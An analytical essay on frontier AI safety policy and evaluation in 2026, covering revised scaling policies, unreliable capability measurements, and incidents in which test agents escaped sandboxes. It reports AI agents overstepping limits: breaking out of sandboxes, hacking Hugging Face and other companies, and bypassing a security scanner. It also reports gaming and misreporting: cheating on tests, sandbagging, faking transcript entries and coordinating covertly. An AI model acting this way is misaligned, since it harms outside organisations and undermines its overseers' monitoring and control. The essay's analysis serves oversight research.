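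Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped that commitment. It also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

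Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the higher research threshold, for example, it recommends that developers make strong arguments that even groups backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, and that models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic does not promise to meet its own recommendations. At that threshold, it plans to research better security, keep and analyze logs of all its critical development work, test its models' behavior, and publish the results.

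Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models at about the higher research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

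The company later softened this a little. In April 2026, it clarified that it could still pause in any circumstances, and by July the policy stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, with no condition that outsiders can check.

Version 3.0 also has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic had never set a formal one, but it had listed cyber operations as an ability it was actively assessing. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic removed the reference without explanation. About six months later, OpenAI judged a model Critical in this area.

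### The argument about acting alone

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

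Anthropic also believed that at higher levels it might need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky also says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could be extremely damaging to the company, with little obvious public benefit. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He doubts that a pause would persuade others to follow. While the evidence remains ambiguous, he expects many people would see a pause as crying wolf and some competitors would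 see it as an opportunity.

Critics reply that the promise was useful even if Anthropic would probably never have kept it. Williams and Freund argue that it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation. They add that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger, because Anthropic would have had to give something up. Publishing a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and then justified going ahead would not have the same effect. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

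Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive about the new policy as they studied it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise that Anthropic would abandon when it mattered. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change its policy but sees the change as the end of its experiment in voluntary self-government.

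Karnofsky's point about pressure is the most persuasive part of Anthropic's case, and it applies to other companies too. Any developer that must stop when its own staff find a dangerous ability has a reason not to find it. OpenAI's Critical rule creates the same incentive. Removing the requirement to stop is only one solution. Another is to give the decision to someone who wouldn't lose out if development stopped, and Anthropic did little of this in version 3.0.

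The argument about competitors is a less convincing explanation for the change. METR and Anthropic had both discussed the problem in 2023, and Karnofsky himself says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. The new factor was that the thresholds that required demanding safeguards were close. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and Karnofsky thought protecting the weights from state-backed thieves might require a pause of several years.

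That objection is strong against a pause of years but much weaker against a pause of a few weeks to repair a sandbox or extend monitoring, which would set a company back very little in the race. Version 3.0 does not distinguish between long and short pauses, and does not require either.

### Internal models and the new laws

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, weighing the dangers of its models against their benefits. The reports cover internally deployed models that pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, including at least any model that carries out large-scale research on its own. If Anthropic finds between reports that it has such a model, it must publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days.

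This covers more of what happens inside a company than most earlier promises did, but it leaves out models in training that the company has not yet deployed internally. Also, 30 days is much too long to wait for a warning about a breach. Anthropic guarantees an outside review only if a report covers a model above the higher research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

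That threshold has been difficult to define. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the rate of AI progress as a whole, so a doubling of researchers' productivity would not count by itself. In July, Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Both clarifications make it easier for a very useful research model to stay below the threshold. Between the two clarifications, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review in other cases, which makes the threshold matter less.

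Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It had conducted safety case reviews before external launches, and it extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models that reached its thresholds for machine learning research. It also began to address models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down, a danger it had left to future versions of the framework in 2024. The safety case reviews are tied to deployment, whereas OpenAI's Critical rule also applies during training.

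New laws led companies to write a second kind of document. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. This framework covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, using the same figures for deaths and damage as California's law.

However, the document covers fewer situations before release. Its procedures apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI says it may assess risks during development, but the document sets no testing schedule for a training run. Its only direct reference to containment is a brief statement, under protections against insiders, that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default.

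The highest tier for cyberattacks is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold but has different consequences. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve further development and internal use. This implies that an unacceptable risk could hold up development, but the document does not require a halt. OpenAI named this document as its official framework under the California law. It left the requirement to halt in the Preparedness Framework, which describes OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

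## Why tests stopped settling the question, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's requirement to halt takes effect only when someone concludes that a model is Critical. By 2026, test results often supported neither that conclusion nor its opposite, so a developer might not know whether its model had crossed a threshold.

METR's time-horizon measurements show the problem most clearly. OpenAI's thresholds don't mention time horizons, but METR uses these measurements to help judge whether a model could automate AI research. METR also publishes its data and code, so outsiders can see where the uncertainty comes from.

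### Too few hard tasks

METR gives a model more than 200 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, and β determines how steeply success falls. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. It measures difficulty in human working time. Many readers mistake it for the length of time a model can work by itself, a misreading that METR (2026) has tried to correct.

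The estimate is most reliable when there are plenty of tasks on both sides of *h*. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more. It had measured human times for just five of those 31, and no task was longer than 30 hours. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called the set "nearly saturated".

On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR could estimate the model's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A developer that considered a ten-hour horizon dangerous could not tell from this result whether the model had crossed that threshold. If horizons double every four months, growing from 8.5 to 55 hours takes almost 11 months.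 A safety buffer that allows for three months of growth is therefore much smaller than the measurement error.

The interval is so wide partly because the curve is shallow. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent success but only a little over one hour at 80 percent, which implies a β of about 0.6. If it had solved 60 percent of 12-hour tasks instead of 50 percent, a difference of about three tasks out of the 31 long ones, the formula would put its horizon at almost 24 hours.

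Choices in the analysis also matter more when a model is near the limit of what the tasks can measure. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20 percent. Excluding the tasks METR had made public reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them.

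In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. A few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve of success rate against task length, and without them the curve could fall more steeply. Reasonable alternative methods mostly gave results inside the published intervals, and the note identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

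Even a perfect estimate of a model's time horizon would be hard to use as a warning. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that sets a buffer as a multiple of the time horizon assumes that each tenfold increase is equally difficult.

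The obvious remedy is to write harder tasks, which METR did in November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did.

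These results are informative because OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes outperforming human research scientists, and a model that can't design a useful experiment probably hasn't reached it. But staff have to mark such tasks by hand, which makes them harder to repeat throughout a training run. Some measures, such as perplexity (how well a model predicts text), never become too easy, but they are a poor guide to whether a model can attack a network.

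Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. In that data, the length of tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied. METR has also found that models do worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. These findings are a good reason to distrust forecasts of fully automated research, but they are less reassuring about cyberattacks, where the attacker often knows at once whether an attempt has worked.

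### Whether cheating counts

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
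|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR (2026) considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

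A gap that large can arise from how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of equal length, solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if testers discard those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. On the shallow curve of Opus 4.6, a 70 percent rate implies a horizon about 17 times as long as a 30 percent rate does.

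METR's usual rule is sensible for a public comparison, because a model that finds the answer hasn't shown it can do the work. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Discarding the attempts wasn't neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

How to treat cheating on a test depends on the danger being assessed. Cheating is poor evidence that a model could run a research program, but better evidence that it can find and exploit weaknesses in software, which matters for a cybersecurity threshold. However, test environments are usually much easier to exploit than hardened systems. A developer about to put many copies of the model in a sandbox should probably worry more about the cheating than about its time horizon.

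METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend, which gave no reason to think Sol was far ahead of other models. This was probably the best available judgment, but it did not come from the test METR had set out to run. METR also had to submit its report to OpenAI for review. It says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

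### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI examined it over part of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, before the model had any safety training. In alignment tests, which check how a model chooses to behave, o3's written reasoning mentioned such a test in 2 percent of samples at the start of this period and 20.6 percent at the end, although the training included no alignment tasks.

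*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 follow-up from OpenAI, reports that in tests of ability, the same kind of awareness stayed at zero throughout. The increase is therefore a reason to doubt reassuring results about how the model behaves, but not evidence that o3 was hiding what it could do. How the model behaves is a different question from whether it has crossed a capability threshold. The paper does report, however, that o3 reasoned more about scoring and oversight in general, including in tests of ability.

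One of their tests checked directly for sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. The model answered questions after learning that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as blocking its own deployment. The sandbagging rate was 1.7 percent late in the RL run and 10.8 percent in the finished model. This shows that a model can deliberately underperform, but the rate in ordinary tests may be far lower because this test gave the model an unusually explicit reason to fail.

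Sandbagging matters more if it is consistent than if it is occasional. If a model sandbags at random in 10.8 percent of attempts, the chance that it does so six times in a row is less than two in a million, and testers who repeat each task will see the ability. But if it holds back whenever a question concerns, for example, a particular type of weapon, repeating the question won't reveal the ability.

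Success on a test is therefore better evidence of a model's abilities than failure, because a model can deliberately fail a problem it could solve. If testers rule out cheating, a correct solution shows that the model has the ability. Evaluation awareness mainly weakens the claim that a model is below a threshold, and a developer needs that claim to continue without stronger safeguards.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't always show that it recognizes a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) instead asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. A model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

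Asking a model whether it is in a test measures whether it can recognize one when asked. It doesn't establish that the model would have wondered about it unprompted, and it assumes that the model answers honestly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one way to detect unprompted awareness. Researchers train a model to add a harmless marker to its code when it believes it is in a test, then look for the marker in cases where the written reasoning mentions no test. The method works only on models trained to add the marker, so a developer can't use it to check an ordinary model.

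Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior is mixed. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its behavior on safety tests. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point when observed, and other work in which models' openly expressed awareness had little effect on their behavior. Testers still can't assume the effect will be small for the next model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

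METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehavior. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks no ordinary test before release could distinguish hidden misbehavior from real improvement, and that doing so would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

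### Abilities that testers don't find

Even a cooperative model may do badly on a test if the testers choose its instructions, tools or reasoning time poorly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that omits these details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail a task without worked examples or tools often succeed with a better setup.

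In each evaluation, METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and manages its work. After the main test, it checks whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. These steps reduce the chance of an avoidable failure, but they can't rule out a better setup.

*EvalDetectBench* showed that small changes in a question's wording can greatly affect how often a model identifies transcripts as tests. When Li and colleagues asked about the likely motivation behind a conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified at most 5 percent of transcripts from two well-known benchmarks as tests. When they asked where the conversation came from, it classified more than 89 percent of the same transcripts as tests. A tester who had asked only the first question would have concluded that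 the model couldn't recognize those benchmarks.

The risk also depends on the number of attempts. A model that completes an attack in 5 percent of attempts would fail a test that requires success half the time. But if the attempts are independent, someone who lets it try 20 times has a 64 percent chance of at least one success. A model makes far more than 20 attempts during an RL run, so for containment, rare successes may matter more than the length of the tasks it can complete half the time.

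Outside testers often have less to work with than the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited access, little information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. More access helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, and METR still couldn't produce a measurement it trusted.

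### A model that changes after the test

A test result describes the model at the checkpoint tested, but training continues afterward. METR's evaluations typically take at least one or two weeks. A time horizon that doubles every four months would grow by about 8 percent in two weeks, which is trivial compared with the other errors, but by about 55 percent over the 11 weeks that METR spent studying AI research at Anthropic in 2026.

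Companies also finish new models while a long study is under way. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. METR's tracker covers only public models, and not all of those, so it gives no warning about unreleased ones.

Training also changes how a model behaves, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Besides the sandbagging test, Apollo Research and OpenAI gave o3 a test in which it had a strong incentive to falsify a log. A checkpoint from late in the RL run misbehaved in 95.2 percent of samples, but after the rest of its training the model did so in only 0.7 percent. A developer that tested only the checkpoint would have greatly overestimated the final model's tendency to falsify logs and underestimated its tendency to sandbag.

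OpenAI couldn't yet say why the first figure had fallen so far. The share of samples in which the model wrote about scoring and oversight also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The model might have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it might have learned not to mention scoring and oversight. Awareness of being tested can also increase during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 percent of cases early in training and in 80 percent by the end.

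Testing more checkpoints would help, but only fast, automated tests are practical at short intervals, and strong models pass those tests first. Studies that might distinguish a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one take too long to run that often. Anthropic faced this trade-off in 2024, when it doubled its testing interval so that staff could do more thorough work.

Testers can instead estimate what the next models will be able to do. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, METR checked whether the model fitted the past trend, extended the trend by six months and asked whether a model at that level would be dangerous. This gives an earlier warning than testing each model as it appears, and the developer can prepare for an upper estimate rather than a likely one. But like a safety buffer, it fails if progress jumps.

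### The cautious reading and its limit

A developer can act before resolving all this uncertainty by assuming that a model is above a threshold unless the developer can show otherwise, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 and early 2026. If the safeguards are practical, this approach addresses all of these problems well, because weak evidence leads to more protection instead of less. It also reduces the incentive to test badly, since a developer that fails to find an ability still has to show that the ability is absent.

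The difficulty comes when strong models do too well on a test for it to show that any of them is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is above a threshold, and that every model above the threshold would pass a capability test. If half of the models below the threshold would also pass, a pass raises the chance to 33 percent. If 95 percent of them would pass, a pass raises it only to 21 percent, so even a perfect score is almost no evidence that the model is above the threshold.

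Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence it could use to persuade other developers and governments to act together.

The result is tolerable for a threshold that requires only safeguards. Every new flagship model gets the same filters and security, so the threshold becomes a general standard for strong models and no longer identifies which models need more protection than the last.

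A threshold that calls for a halt can't work this way for long. If a developer had to stop whenever it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have to stop work on every strong model, including some no more dangerous than those already in use. The alternative is to require positive evidence of danger before stopping, which shifts the burden of proof in the developer's favor at the level where a mistake would do the most harm. METR had already taken a step in that direction when it placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical without a reliable measurement. OpenAI would soon have to make a similar decision about Astra.

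METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, shows that tests can fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the benchmarks have enough tasks. Anthropic's higher research threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had probably been crossed already.

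She may be right, but the interval includes values above and below two, and METR and Anthropic used different baselines. METR compared the pace with the period before October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to progress from 2018 to 2024. On the cautious reading, Anthropic should treat the threshold as crossed. It would then have to do the same for each stronger model it trains, so it would need evidence about the safeguards, rather than the threshold, to decide which models it could safely continue to train.

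## Models that acted outside their test environments, spring and summer 2026

In 2026, the best evidence of whether developers' safeguards worked came from the safeguards' failures. In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers events from April onward. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examines what the agents did and why. Both reports appeared on August 26.

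### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, the model has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses such results to judge how capable a model is and which safeguards it needs. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar scale that it never planned to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

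The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But all the sandboxes connected to one internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

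### From a note in May to a break-in in July

On May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file for its task left a note on the shared service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the service as a message board. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time.

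A month later, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation took administrator control of the service. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use made the service fail on July 4.

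Security staff then found the compromise, took the service offline and rebuilt it, which erased the board. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

By July 8, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. On July 10, one of them found working, publicly exposed Hugging Face login credentials. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers, gained full control of at least one machine, copied some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026).

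Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its own AI-assisted monitoring flagged. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. By then it had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company first tried to analyze them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so it used an openly available Chinese model on its own machines. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

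The agents had meanwhile resumed attacking OpenAI's own systems. An alert for unusual activity there went off at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, which was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced this on July 21, ten days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face and eight weeks after agents had first reached the internet without permission.

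OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down everything involving that family of research models. On July 29, it found another checkpoint from the family still running.

### Seven hundred attackers

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on July 8. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. The research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

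In July, OpenAI believed that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. The agents had already obtained their flags by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had done it too. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

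Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway. Others refused, and OpenAI found a few that tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but they accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. They acknowledge that they could not rule out being misled by Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

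OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that this window was narrow. The window excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems and how the behavior arose in training. The investigators' terms also kept them from assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. The evidence on all of these subjects comes mainly from OpenAI.

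### Monitors that did not cover the test

OpenAI's monitors already covered many of its frontier RL runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on this evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

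An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on June 27 responders let an evaluation continue even though they knew it was causing the trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes both warning signs that OpenAI missed and ones it failed to act on. Extending the monitors to every evaluation fixes the gap in coverage but does not address the failure of judgment in June, when responders had the relevant facts.

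Monitors also need an accurate record. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents in their data showed interest in altering their own transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and did not try to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor could still have caught them.

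OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings can both be true only if the monitors read a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. It matters which record they read, because a future model might fake entries to mislead a monitor.

### A threshold test that created the danger

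OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. It switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers, because otherwise the test would have measured the classifiers instead of the model. It also ran the agents without the instructions about staying within bounds that its products give a model, and without the second model that reviews risky actions in some of those products.

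Some agents had far more time to reason than any OpenAI product allows. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the message board. Good elicitation requires weaker restraints and more time, so testing whether a model is dangerous can itself put outsiders at risk. The developer also has to run the test before it knows how strong the sandbox needs to be.

In a later experiment, OpenAI restored the standard instructions and the rest of its product setup. The rate at which models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks then fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. Even the lower rate could lead to some attacks, because OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents.

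OpenAI could probably have kept two of these protections, the monitor and the reviewer, and still measured the model's hacking ability accurately. A classifier that refuses hacking tasks will lower a model's score on a hacking test, but a monitor that only observes won't, and a reviewer that blocks only attacks on systems outside the test shouldn't lower it much.

### Failures that spread from agent to agent

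The agents' attempts in July weren't independent, and this changed the size of the breach more than its likelihood.

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, two will get out on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 86 percent. If the first to get out posts its method where 1,200 others can read and use it, the chance that at least one gets out is still about 86 percent, but the average number that do rises from two to more than a thousand.

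These numbers are only illustrative, and they don't account for agents sharing partial discoveries, which can let them find a way out that none of them would have found alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached by itself. To get results that would help the others, some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. Testing agents one at a time may therefore underestimate what many copies of a model can do together.

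The behavior also continued after the repair. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board existed, and agents running that model built another board two days after staff brought the rebuilt service online. On July 19, agents running a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access.

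OpenAI traces the communication partly to training in which models learned to work together through an approved tool. It reviewed one of the runs that produced the research model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply during the run. Cheating and probing of the surrounding systems also rose. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high score, so training reinforced the behavior.

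### The long-running model and Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, milder warning. The company had built a model to work by itself for very long periods, and in May announced that it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When some staff began using the model, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, and the company paused its internal use.

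In one case, OpenAI staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's public instructions called for submitting results to a page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and submitted its results there. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea, and a series of record-setting entries cited it. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions. The model worked around the scanner and openly explained that it was doing so.

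OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When staff replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out first. OpenAI seems to have based its severity rating on the outcome rather than on what the model tried to do.

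The company restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on July 20. That day, it also traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. It had deliberately left the new safeguards off during the ExploitGym evaluation.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. It began its review on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents in which Claude gained access to real organizations' systems. The models were running without the usual classifiers and monitoring, though they had received their normal safety training.

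Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the connection was actually live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped run the evaluations. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) describes the models as breaking out of an isolated environment, but on Anthropic's account the environment was already connected to the internet. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal prototype. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real.

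| Incident | When it happened | Outsiders affected | Developer's stated cause | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Spring or early summer; OpenAI gives no exact date | One public coding project | Persistence that existing tests had not captured | At least several weeks |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | Failures of alignment, security and monitoring | Ten days |
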